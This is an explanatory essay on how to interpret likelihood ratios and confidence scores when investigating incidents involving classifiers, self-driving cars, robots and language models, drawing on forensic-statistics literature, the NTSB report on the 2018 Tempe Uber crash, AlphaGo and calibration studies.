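A number that a program labels a likelihood ratio may not be a sound one. In *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex*, Noé, Nautsch and colleagues (2025) define calibration for log-likelihood ratios (LLRs) as "the LLR of the LLR is the LLR". This means that a reported ratio of 19 should occur 19 times as often among armed people as among unarmed people. Investigators can check this on any labelled set, whatever its mix of the two groups.

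*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) reports a score that failed a similar check. The score adds up log-likelihood ratios to decide between two hypotheses about a language model. When the researchers fitted a logistic regression to it, the slope was below 1, so the score overstated the evidence. A slope of 0.5, for instance, would mean halving every log-likelihood ratio, or taking the square root of the likelihood ratio. A reported likelihood ratio of 171 would then become about 13.

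Researchers often sum up the quality of a whole set of likelihood ratios in one figure, the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr. van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues (2024), in *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*, give it as

$$C_{llr} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{N_1}\sum_{i}\log_2\left(1+\frac{1}{LR_i}\right)+\frac{1}{N_2}\sum_{j}\log_2\left(1+LR_j\right)\right]$$

The first sum covers the *N*₁ cases where H₁ is true and the second covers the *N*₂ cases where H₂ is true. Each case adds a penalty, which is small if the ratio strongly favours the true hypothesis and large if it strongly favours the false one. A ratio of 19 adds a penalty of 0.07 if the person is armed and 4.32 if the person is unarmed.

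A system that always reports a ratio of 1 gets a penalty of log₂ 2 = 1 for every case, so its Cllr is 1. A perfect system, with infinite ratios for armed people and ratios of zero for unarmed people, has a Cllr of 0. A Cllr above 1 means that, by this measure, users would do worse trusting the ratios than ignoring them.

A test set of four people is far too small for real use, but it shows how the penalties work. Two armed people have ratios of 19 and 4, and one unarmed person has a ratio of 1/19. The result depends heavily on the other unarmed person:

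| Ratio for the other unarmed person | Cllr |
|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.51 |
| 19 | 1.20 |
| 171 | 1.97 |

Cllr also measures errors that don't change the ranking of cases. The school detector has a Cllr of 0.27 if everyone who did not set off the alarm is added to the three score ranges above as a fourth group, with a ratio of 0.10. If an analyst wrongly believed that only a tenth of the calibration set was armed, and so made every ratio nine times too large, the detector would still rank everyone in the same order, but Cllr would rise to 0.55. Analysts can separate discrimination errors from calibration errors by applying PAV to the test results, which mimics perfect calibration, and calculating Cllr again. Here, 0.27 of the 0.55 would be due to imperfect discrimination between armed and unarmed people, and the other 0.28 to poor calibration.

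The most accurate classifier does not necessarily have the best Cllr. McCarthy and colleagues collected data from people who each carried four iPhones while doing 19 activities, then tested how well classifiers could tell apart each pair of activities in people left out of training. Random forest classified 86.6% of cases correctly and CatBoost 85.0%. With logistic-regression calibration, though, CatBoost had the better (lower) average Cllr, 0.504 against 0.609. Changing CatBoost's calibration method made less difference, as its average Cllr was 0.511 with kernel density estimation and 0.546 with bell curves.

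Of the 171 pairs, 167 had a Cllr below 1. The four exceptions included going up versus down in an elevator and riding a train versus a tram. The train and tram ratios were fairly well calibrated, with a calibration loss of only 0.08 in a Cllr of 1.02, but the phone data did not distinguish the two activities well.

It is hard to say what counts as a good Cllr between 0 and 1. Van Lierop and colleagues reviewed 136 publications on automated likelihood-ratio systems, 80 of which reported Cllr. Values ranged from 0.0002 to 0.98 for speaker recognition and from 0.12 to 1.66 for face comparison. These differences may come more from the test data than from the methods. A vendor's Cllr of 0.3 is therefore hard to judge without knowing how difficult the test was, and an average over easy images is a poor guide to how the system performs on umbrellas. Barlow and colleagues add that the test cases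 should resemble the case at hand as closely as possible.

### What a score throws away

All the ratios so far are score-based, meaning they compare how often a single number occurs under each hypothesis. A feature-based likelihood ratio uses the measurements themselves, such as the chemical composition of a piece of glass. When the question is whether two items share a source, the numerator of the feature-based ratio measures similarity, or how well the trace from the scene fits the suspect's item, and the denominator measures typicality, or how common such a trace is in the relevant population.

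A pure similarity score leaves out typicality, which is how common the matching features are. Suppose half of all window panes have the same composition, and the other half are spread evenly over 500 rare compositions, each found in 0.1% of panes. A fragment from a crime scene matches glass on a suspect's coat. The feature-based ratio is 1/0.5, or 2, if the composition is the common one, and 1/0.001, or 1,000, if it is a rare one. A score that records only "match" is the same in both cases. Two unrelated panes match about 25% of the time, nearly always because both have the common composition, so every match gets a ratio of about 4. That overstates the evidence by a factor of 2 when the glass is common and understates it by a factor of 250 when the glass is rare.

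In *Taking account of typicality in calculation of likelihood ratios*, Morrison (2025) argues that forensic scientists should not use methods with this defect, and shows that converting the measurements to percentile ranks before comparing them does not fix it. The objection applies to face searches, where a 93% similarity between two ordinary-looking faces may be weaker evidence than the same similarity between two unusual ones.

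Others accept that score-based ratios lose information but deny that this makes them wrong. In the glass example, 4 is the correct ratio for someone who knows only that the panes match. *Common or specific source, features or scores* (Boonstra, Meester and Slooten, 2024) proves that properly using new information can never raise the expected loss of the best decision. Using a score is therefore at least as good as using no evidence, and using the full measurements is at least as good as using the score.

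*From specific-source feature-based to common-source score-based likelihood-ratio systems* (Vergeer, 2026) ranks several types of system and reaches a similar conclusion. The systems that performed best in theory were generally the hardest to build, and even the lowest-ranked did better than the prior odds alone. But the ranking assumes that every system is well calibrated, which is often in dispute after an incident. It also does not help the suspect with common glass if the laboratory could have measured how common the glass was.

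The loss of information is less predictable for a neural network. If a classifier had learned the true probability of a weapon for every image, reducing an image to a score would lose no information about whether it showed a weapon. Real classifiers fall short of this, and can give the same score to a half-hidden pistol and to an umbrella that a person would recognise at once. Vergeer notes that, for networks that compare two items, nobody knows how, or even whether, the score reflects rarity. If the school has kept the image, an investigator may therefore learn more from looking at it than from refining the likelihood ratio for a score of 0.95.

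Feature-based likelihood ratios are hard to calculate because they require modeling many measurements at once, and a model that fits badly can give very misleading results. Vergeer (2026), in *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science*, tested whether a different way of training the model could help. The data were levels of 18 elements, measured relative to silicon, in 1,053 glass panels from casework at the Netherlands Forensic Institute. The model describes how composition varies between panels and how repeated measurements of one panel vary. Vergeer trained it as a neural network to minimize Cllr, instead of using the usual approach of fitting both kinds of variation directly.

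Each run used a third of the panels for training, a third for choosing the best version and a third for testing. Because the results depended heavily on which panels were in the test group, Vergeer repeated the process with 21 random splits. The basic model had an average Cllr of 0.22. The best version, which allowed measurements to vary more for some panels than for others and accounted for the uncertainty about this, reached 0.034. The institute's existing method, which calculates a feature-based ratio and then recalibrates it, still did better, at 0.022. After recalibration, however, the final number no longer equals similarity divided by typicality.

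A system can have a very low Cllr and still perform poorly when the prior odds are low. Cllr measures performance at prior odds of 1 to 1, so Vergeer also checked a typical run of the best version, with a Cllr of about 0.02, at other prior odds. At prior odds of 1 to 1,000 or lower, it did worse than a system that always reports a likelihood ratio of 1, because its largest ratios were poorly calibrated. The invented school's prior odds are 1 to 9,999, so a very low Cllr from the vendor would not show that the detector's highest scores can be trusted there.

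## Choosing the question the score is asked to answer

A likelihood ratio compares two hypotheses, so a score that is strong evidence on one question can be worthless on another. In the invented school example, the score of 0.95 has a likelihood ratio of 19 for "armed" against "unarmed". That ratio cannot help a court decide whether the student threatened anyone, and it would be much lower if "armed" were compared with "holding something shaped like a gun".

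### The hierarchy of propositions

Forensic scientists sort the questions in a case into levels, known as the "hierarchy of propositions". *Evaluating Forensic DNA evidence* (Meakin, Kokshoorn and colleagues, 2020) traces this hierarchy to a 1998 paper by Cook and colleagues, which had three levels: source, activity and offence. Suppose police find blood on a suspect's shoe after someone has stamped on a victim's head. The source-level question is whether the blood came from the victim. The activity-level question is whether the attacker wore that shoe during the stamping. The offence-level question is whether the suspect is guilty of assault, which also depends on intent.

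Evidence that is strong at one level may be weak at the next. In *Case Assessment and Interpretation of Expert Evidence*, a 2014 guide for courts produced under the Royal Statistical Society, Jackson, Aitken and Roberts imagine a robbery in which a masked intruder ties a woman's wrists with her tights. DNA on the tights matches a suspect. A full DNA profile has about a one in a billion chance of matching an unrelated person, so the match would be extremely strong evidence that the DNA is his. But the suspect says he brushed against a woman's legs in a crowded pub earlier that evening, and the victim remembers a man doing so. His DNA could be on the tights whether or not he was the intruder, so the match alone does not help decide who tied her wrists. A scientist would have to examine how much of his DNA was on the tights and where, since tying a knot should leave more than brushing past.

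Moving up a level can also make the evidence stronger. In the guide's version of the stamping case, the DNA in the blood has a likelihood ratio of 1,000, and the shoe's sole pattern, which matches marks on the victim's face, has a ratio of 50. If the two are independent, they combine to 50,000. At the activity level, the scientist can also use the bloodstain pattern on the shoe. Its probability is 0.75 if the attacker wore this shoe and 0.002 if not, so its ratio is 375 and the total rises to about 18.8 million. If the suspect then says he accidentally kicked the victim's head once while running for a taxi, the ratio could fall sharply, because that would also put the victim's blood on his shoe.

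A murder conviction depended on the difference between levels. In 2001 an English jury convicted Barry George of shooting the television presenter Jill Dando. The evidence included a single particle of firearms residue that investigators had found in his coat pocket almost a year after the murder. The trial concentrated on whether the particle could have come from the murder weapon. As Jackson and colleagues recount, the prosecution's firearms expert later considered the probability of finding one such particle if George was the killer, and if he was not. The expert put both probabilities at 1 in 100, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2007, the judge at the retrial excluded the particle, and the jury acquitted George.

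Meakin and colleagues use the term "activity level fallacy" for using a source-level ratio to answer a question about what somebody did. An investigator could easily make this mistake with a face-recognition search. If a suspect agrees that he is the man on a shop's video but says he was only shopping, even a very high similarity score is not evidence that he stole anything.

Source-level hypotheses are sometimes enough. A European guideline quoted in *The Importance of Critically Examining the Level of Propositions* accepts them where the court is unlikely to misread them as answers about the alleged activity. Its example is a large, fresh bloodstain at the point where a burglar broke in, when the suspect says he has never been there. The equivalent at the school would be a student who denies having a weapon, under a rule against bringing in any weapon. The dispute would then be almost entirely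 about what the object is. A weapon detector cannot help settle a dispute about intent. DNA has the same limit, as Hicks, Buckleton and colleagues (2022) note in *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation*, because it cannot show consent, premeditation or intent.

An AI incident also raises questions about the system and the people who relied on it. The table gives pairs of hypotheses for a variant of the invented school case in which the student walks away and nobody recovers the object.

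| Question | Hypothesis | Alternative | Evidence that could separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was the object? | A weapon | An umbrella | The score, the image, witnesses |
| What did the student do with it? | Pointed it at the guard | Held it low | Video, witnesses |
| What did the student intend? | To threaten the guard | To put it away | Messages, interviews |
| What did the detector react to? | The object | The position of the student's hand | Scores for copies of the image with the object or the hand edited out |
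| Why did the guard act? | The screen showed "95%" | The alarm light came on | The design of the screen, the guard's account |

The 0.95 is mainly evidence of what the object was. It could also be weak evidence of what the student did, if the detector gives that score more often to a pointed pistol than to one held low. If it did so 10% of the time for a pointed pistol and 5% for one held low, the likelihood ratio would be 2.

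### How the alternative changes the ratio

"Unarmed" covers people with umbrellas, phones, water bottles and empty hands, and they don't all have the same chance of scoring 0.95. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2016) deals with such mixed hypotheses by averaging over the explanations within each one:

$$LR = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,p(s \mid H_{1i})}{\sum_j v_j\,p(s \mid H_{2j})}$$

The weights *w* and *v* express how plausible each explanation is before anyone sees the score, given that its hypothesis is true. Each set of weights adds up to 1.

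In the invented calibration set in which half the people were armed, 7.6% of armed people and 0.4% of unarmed people scored 0.95. Suppose that 200 of the 5,000 unarmed people were holding a dark, gun-shaped object, and that these 200 included 12 of the 20 unarmed people who scored 0.95.

| Alternative to "armed" | Images | Scoring 0.95 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unarmed | 5,000 | 20 (0.4%) | 19 |
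| Unarmed, holding a dark, gun-shaped object | 200 | 12 (6%) | 1.3 |
| Unarmed, holding nothing of that kind | 4,800 | 8 (0.17%) | 46 |

The score is fairly good evidence that the student was holding something gun-shaped, but it hardly distinguishes a pistol from a folded umbrella. If a witness saw a dark object of that shape and the only dispute is what it was, the relevant ratio is 1.3, and a lawyer who quoted 19 would greatly overstate the evidence.

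Narrowing the alternative to unarmed people carrying something gun-shaped also changes the prior odds. At the school door, there are 9,999 unarmed entries for every armed one. If 4% of the unarmed people carry something gun-shaped, as in the calibration set, there are about 400 such people for every armed person. Multiplying odds of 1 to 400 by the unrounded ratio of 1.27 gives posterior odds of about 1 to 316. This is consistent with the earlier figure of 1 to 526 for all unarmed people, because 60% of the unarmed people who score 0.95 are holding gun-shaped objects.

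The ratio for "unarmed" also depends on the weather. If rain raised the share of unarmed people with gun-shaped objects from 4% to 20%, the ratio would fall from 19 to 5.7 even with the same detector. An expert cannot determine from the detector how much weight to give each explanation for the score, and in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* the decision maker supplies those weights. The relative weights of two explanations do not matter if both make the score equally probable. If phones and water bottles score 0.95 equally often, nobody needs to know which is more common at the door.

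If a suspect declines to give any account, Hicks and colleagues accept that a scientist can use a simple negation, such as "the student did not have a weapon", but they want the report to explain what "not" covers. They warn that a negation tends to maximise the apparent value of the evidence for the main hypothesis. The scientist should also offer to repeat the evaluation if the suspect later gives an account.

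Tailoring the alternative to the result causes the opposite problem. A defence lawyer might propose that the student was carrying "an object that the detector scores at 0.95". Under that alternative, a score of 0.95 is certain, so the likelihood ratio is 0.076, and the score appears to favour the student by about 13 to 1. Hicks and colleagues treat a similar statement, "the stain came from someone with the same DNA profile", as an explanation and not a proper hypothesis. They recommend choosing the hypotheses from the circumstances of the case, ideally before anyone knows the result. At the school, an alternative such as "a dark, gun-shaped object" should come from a witness or the student, not from a search for things that would fool the detector.

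### The Tempe crash

On March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software had registered. The pedestrian, a 49-year-old woman, was pushing a bicycle across the road just before 10 p.m., away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 45 mph. An operator in the driver's seat was responsible for watching the road and taking over in an emergency.

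The software labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its label and earlier positions. It generally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and it treated an "other" object as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the positions recorded before the change.

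| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several changes between vehicle and other | Changing between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
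| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The first label came from radar and the later ones from lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The software never labelled the woman a pedestrian. Until the last second and a half, it either classified her as stationary or predicted that she would travel along the next lane, although she was walking steadily across the road.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the woman. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have required harder braking than Uber allowed the software to use. Uber had programmed a one-second delay, called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over, but the car did not alert her that the delay had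 begun. When it ended, the permitted braking still could not prevent a collision. The software was not designed to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after.

The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. Video showed her looking down for about five of the last six seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no such activity.

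The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed by assessing safety risks inadequately, overseeing operators ineffectively, and doing too little to keep them from becoming complacent about the automation. It attributed all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed as contributing factors the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

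The published timeline contains no confidence scores. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that the timeline has a new entry only when the label or the predicted path changed. To use invented numbers, the label "vehicle" at 4.2 seconds could reflect scores of 0.41 for vehicle and 0.40 for pedestrian, which would mean the software came close to recognising her as a pedestrian. It could also reflect scores of 0.97 and 0.01, which would mean the software did not come close. Uber also gave investigators a playback of the sensor data, but readers of the published timeline cannot tell which happened.

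Scores could have added something to one of the NTSB's main conclusions, and little or nothing to the others:

| Conclusion | Evidence for it | What scores could have added |
|---|---|---|
| Uber did not adequately manage the software's limits, including its inability to classify the pedestrian | Labels, predicted paths, Uber's testing practices | How close "pedestrian" came to being the label |
| The rule against braking only to soften a crash increased the risk | The software's design | Nothing |
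| An attentive operator would probably have had time to react | Sight lines, road layout, braking tests | Nothing |
| The operator was distracted | Video, phone and streaming records | Nothing |
| Uber's oversight of operators was inadequate | Company records, interviews | Nothing |

Scores from earlier trips might have been more useful than scores from the crash, which could not show whether Uber could have discovered the software's weakness beforehand. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. If logs from those trips had recorded the software repeatedly switching between labels for people crossing the road, they would have been evidence that Uber could have discovered the problem.

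### Would a different score have changed the outcome?

An investigator can use the counterfactual test to check whether a score caused harm, by asking what would have happened if only the score had been different. At the invented school, the alarm would not have gone off if the score had been 0.79. A score of 0.99 would have made no difference to a guard who saw only a light.

In the Tempe case, a briefly higher score for "pedestrian" would probably not have saved the woman. If it had changed the label at 2.6 seconds, the software would have discarded her earlier positions again. The software also wasn't designed to allow by default for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's observed movement, but only if it kept labelling the person a pedestrian. A correct label from 5.2 seconds onwards might therefore have changed the outcome. Keeping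 her earlier positions when the label changed might also have changed it, even if every label had still been wrong.

Uber later simulated the crash by running the recorded sensor data through its September 2018 software. According to the *Vehicle Automation Report*, the new version labelled the victim a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross the car's path, and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. But the new version also kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed, allowed for people crossing away from crosswalks, and no longer delayed braking. The simulation therefore suggests that the new software would have prevented the crash, but it doesn't show which change mattered.

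To isolate the score's effect, an engineer would have to run the original software on the original data and raise only the score for "pedestrian". This replay becomes less reliable as soon as the car responds differently. If the simulated car brakes at 4 seconds, the recorded sensor data no longer match what its sensors would have detected from its new position. The engineer then has to model the rest of the scene, including whether the woman would have kept walking at the same speed.

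Volvo's simulation similarly had to assume that the sensors worked perfectly and the driver did nothing. It tested the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In 20 simulated variations of the woman's walking speed and direction, the factory system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. On those assumptions, leaving the factory system on could have saved her life without any change to the scores in Uber's software.

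Removing the one-second delay would have done little good unless Uber also relaxed its limit on how quickly braking could build up. Based on the speeds in the NTSB's timeline, the car covered about 22 metres in its last 1.2 seconds. Uber capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared. A rough calculation suggests that braking at the cap for that whole distance would have cut the impact speed from 39 to about 18 mph. But under the build-up limit, the software would have needed more than a second to reach the cap, and the car would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph.

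On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi also hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the taxi tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise told regulators in a recall notice that November that the car should have stayed where it was. The misclassification caused the dragging but neither of the first two impacts. If the software acted on whichever label scored highest, a score of 0.6 for "side collision" would have led to the same manoeuvre as 0.99.

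Under the counterfactual test, both the false alert and the principal's failure to see the cancellation were causes in the Kenwood High School case, because police would have stayed away if either had not happened. The test does not measure how much blame each deserves. The 90 percent confidence score reported in the lawsuit matters to causation only if a somewhat lower score would have stayed below the alarm threshold, or if someone saw the score and relied on it.

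### Judging people who did not know the outcome

Once people know how something ended, they tend to overestimate how predictable it was, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested its effect on judgments of negligence in an experiment published in 1995. They asked some participants whether a city should take precautions against a possible flood, and three-quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify the expense. Other participants learned that a flood had happened, and a majority judged the city negligent for not taking the precautions. Instructions designed to counteract the bias made no significant difference.

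The invented guard could face the same problem. If the guard lets a student with a score of 0.95 walk past and the student turns out to have a pistol, investigators might see the score as a warning nobody could reasonably have ignored, even though about 526 unarmed people get this score at that door for every armed person who does. If the guard calls armed police and the object is an umbrella, the same investigators might think the false alarm was obvious. The guard had the same evidence in both cases, so the outcome should not change the investigators' view of whether the decision was reasonable.

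Knowledge of the outcome can also affect the tests that investigators run. Four days after the Tempe crash, a police officer drove the car towards another officer, who was standing with a bicycle near where the woman had crossed, and reported seeing the other officer from 637 feet away. But the driver was going only 5 mph and was looking for her. The NTSB was more cautious about what an attentive operator would have noticed. It observed that drivers don't usually look beyond their own lane while going round a curve, so even an attentive one might have missed the woman at first. The car came out of the curve 3.9 seconds before impact, about 243 feet from the crash site. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start to respond.

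Investigators also need to establish whether the operator saw the score. The tablet in the Tempe car showed the route and the car's movement, and it displayed nothing that called for a response before the crash. The changing labels therefore could not have warned the operator, whatever their scores. The NTSB criticized her for not watching the road.

Its criticism of Uber relies largely on what the company could have known before the crash, which was enough to make the risk foreseeable. Research had already shown that people monitor automation poorly and detect failures less well when failures are rare. The operator had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. Uber trained its operators to expect people crossing outside crosswalks, and several operators told investigators they routinely encountered such people.

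Investigators can look for similar evidence about a confidence score. Training materials may show what operators learned about its meaning, and earlier alerts may show how often a high score had been wrong. Investigators can also show the original screen to comparable operators who do not know what happened and ask what they would do. If most of them would have acted as the operator did, it is hard to argue that the operator should have interpreted the score differently.

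## What the confidence of a policy or a language model measures

A detector's score concerns an object in front of the camera, but a robot may log a score for its own next move, and a language model may produce one for text it has just generated. Suppose the invented school also has a robot that carries packages along the corridors. It hits a student, and investigators find the log entry "pass left, 0.95". The meaning of that score depends on how engineers trained the robot's policy, the model that chooses its actions, but investigators could easily read it as a 95% chance that passing on the left was safe. The robot's figures, like the detector's, are invented.

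### Action probabilities

In imitation learning, engineers train a policy to predict what people did in recordings of the task. If demonstrators steering the robot by remote control passed on the left in 95 of 100 similar situations, a policy that fits the recordings well gives "pass left" a probability of about 0.95. This estimates how often the demonstrators chose the action, even if they chose it out of habit. If nobody stepped out of a classroom during the recordings, the 0.95 does not reflect that danger. A low probability is not evidence of a mistake. If half the demonstrators passed on the left and half on the right, both safely, each action gets 0.5.

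In reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions, and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. Suppose passing on the left succeeds 51% of the time and passing on the right 50%. Always passing on the left gives the most reward on average, so training pushes the probability of choosing it towards 1, even though it fails almost half the time. The reward may also leave out what matters after an incident. For example, if it counts only fast deliveries, a high probability reflects how fast an action tends to be rather than how safe it is.

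Engineers often add an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over several actions. For a single choice between actions with average rewards *Q*, and a bonus of weight α, the best policy is

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{Q(a)/\alpha}}{\sum_b e^{Q(b)/\alpha}}$$

The policy chooses to pass on the left with a probability of 0.52 when α is 0.1 and more than 0.999 when α is 0.001, although passing on the left has a 51% chance of success in both cases.

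Training may also stop well short of the best policy. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, show why a policy is slow to adopt actions it rarely tries. If *J* is the policy's average reward, *u*ᵢ the average reward of action *i* and ηᵢ its logit, then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

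Training changes the logit for stopping in proportion to the slope of expected reward with respect to that logit. Suppose stopping earns a reward of 1 and the only alternative earns 0. If the robot already stops half the time, the slope is 0.25. If it stops once in a thousand tries, the slope is about 0.001, or about 250 times smaller. A low logged probability for stopping may therefore mean only that the robot seldom tried it in training.

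The sampling temperature also changes the confidence score. It rescales the logits as temperature scaling does, but it is used to control how random the choices are. The table uses logits of 1.65 for passing on the left, 0.90 for passing on the right and 0 for stopping.

| Temperature | Pass left | Pass right | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
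| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.05 | below 0.01 |

The robot's preferences are the same in every row. If the software always takes the most probable action, the robot passes on the left at all four temperatures, and only the logged confidence differs. An investigator comparing this robot's 0.95 with another robot's 0.60 needs both temperature settings.

### Value estimates and AlphaGo

Some systems also calculate a value estimate, a prediction of how well things will turn out. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used both kinds of number. Its policy network, which selected moves, first learned from thousands of expert games and then improved by playing against itself, according to Google DeepMind, which built it. Its value network predicted the probability that a position would lead to a win, according to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player*.

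A move can have a low probability but a high action value, which is an estimate of the prospects after playing it. Google put the chance of a human playing AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo played it and won. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* reasons that the move must have had a very high action value to overcome such a low probability. An investigator who had only the 1 in 10,000 figure might have mistaken the move, one of the most admired of the match, for a malfunction.

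In the fourth game, Lee's move 78 also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human, by Google's figures. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) records that AlphaGo made a mistake on move 79 and lost after 180 moves. Its value estimate was misleading in this game. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that the value network's output was about 70% at move 79 and "dived" on move 87 (WGBH, 2016).

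The loss alone does not show that 70% was wrong, because a well-calibrated program loses three in ten of the games in which it estimates a 70% chance of winning. The sudden drop eight moves later is better evidence of a misjudgment, though it is less clear what the misjudgment was. *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that Redmond, a professional player who commentated on the match, reviewed the game and became convinced that move 78 did not work. If Redmond was right, 70% may have been reasonable for a player who would find the correct reply, but too high for a program about to choose the wrong one.

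A value estimate therefore depends on what the system will do next as well as on the current situation. It is closer to what investigators want to know than an action probability is, but it still predicts only success as the engineers defined it. A value of 0.95 for the school's robot might mean that the robot would probably deliver the package.

### Testing action probabilities on robots

Many robot policies have no value estimate, so researchers have tested whether action probabilities can be used instead. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* tests this on simulated robot arms. The policies build each movement from several tokens, one for each direction of motion in some models. The study averages the probabilities of the chosen tokens before the first movement and compares that average with whether the robot completes the whole task, over 500 trials for each set of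 tasks. To calculate its main measure, the expected calibration error, the study groups trials with similar scores and averages the gap between score and success rate across the groups.

A policy called OpenVLA was more successful and better calibrated on one set of tasks than on another. It succeeded in 88.0% of trials that involved putting groceries in a basket, with a calibration error of 0.060. A version trained for a set that included two-part tasks, such as putting both a soup and a tomato sauce in the basket, succeeded in 53.2% of trials, with an error of 0.381. High success did not guarantee good calibration, since another policy, UniVLA, succeeded in 97.2% of trials on one set but had an error of 0.162. Its scores must mostly have been too low, because it failed so rarely.

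The error also depends on how engineers combine the token probabilities into a score. Across four sets of tasks, UniVLA's average error was 0.123 when the score was the mean of the token probabilities, 0.336 when it was the lowest and 0.049 when it was the highest. For OpenVLA, however, using the highest probability gave the largest error of the three. The wording of the instruction also had an effect, and averaging OpenVLA's scores over 20 rewordings of the same instruction cut its error on the grocery tasks from 0.060 to 0.036.

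Scores were most reliable about halfway through a task and less reliable near the start and end. A robot that has knocked over a bottle can still assign a high probability to its next movement, even though the task can no longer succeed. The score just before or after a collision may therefore be a poor guide to whether the robot's software had detected a problem. These results come from simulated tasks much like those in training, and they may not hold for a robot in a crowded corridor.

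### Three measures for language models

A language model's token probabilities are action probabilities in which each action is the next piece of text. The probability of a whole answer *z* to a prompt *x* is the product of its token probabilities:

$$P(z \mid x) = \prod_i P(z_i \mid x, z_1, \ldots, z_{i-1})$$

An answer of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has an overall probability of 0.36. Software that logs the average token probability would record 0.95 for the same answer.

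Neither figure is the model's confidence in a claim, because many strings of tokens can express the same claim. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that could answer a question about France's capital with "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Suppose these answers have probabilities of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.20, and answers naming other cities share the remaining 0.15. The most probable string has a probability of 0.40, but the claim that the capital is Paris has a probability of 0.85, the sum of the first three.

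A single token can also have a high probability that has little to do with the facts. If a model asked for Australia's capital has already written "Syd", it will give "ney" a probability close to 1, although the capital is Canberra.

Adding up the probabilities of every possible phrasing is impractical, so researchers estimate the total from agreement across repeated samples. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the share in the largest group as the confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the estimate is 0.70, with a standard error of about 0.06. Investigators can measure agreement after an incident even if nobody logged it, as long as they still have the same model and input. But agreement measures how consistently the model gives an answer rather than whether the answer is correct, so a model that has learned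 a popular misconception may repeat it in all 50 samples and receive a confidence of 1.0.

The third measure is stated confidence, such as "I am 95% sure". This figure can vary between samples, like the rest of the text. The model might generate "95%" in 60 samples out of 100 and "80%" in the others, but a log would show only the figure generated that time.

### How post-training and reasoning affect calibration

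Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all the base models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated by the agreement measure when they answered in a word or a sentence. Small models were about as well calibrated as large ones.

The proposed explanation is that training penalises a model for giving too little probability to the text that actually follows. Suppose a model is right on 60% of the questions where its agreement is 70%. Shifting some probability away from its most likely answers to those questions would reduce the penalty, so training should remove the error if the model can learn to make that shift. To make the shift, the model must be able to predict its likely answer before it starts writing. Part of this argument is proved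 and part is conjecture, but the experiments support it.

Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, often uses a different kind of reward and can break this mechanism. In one family of models based on Mistral-7B, the base model and a version trained on example answers were better calibrated than a version also trained on ranked pairs of answers. Step-by-step reasoning can break it too, because the model often cannot predict its final answer until it has worked through the problem. On mathematics problems, base models that reasoned first were underconfident. In one set of problems, their most common answer was almost always right but was often only modestly more common than the others.

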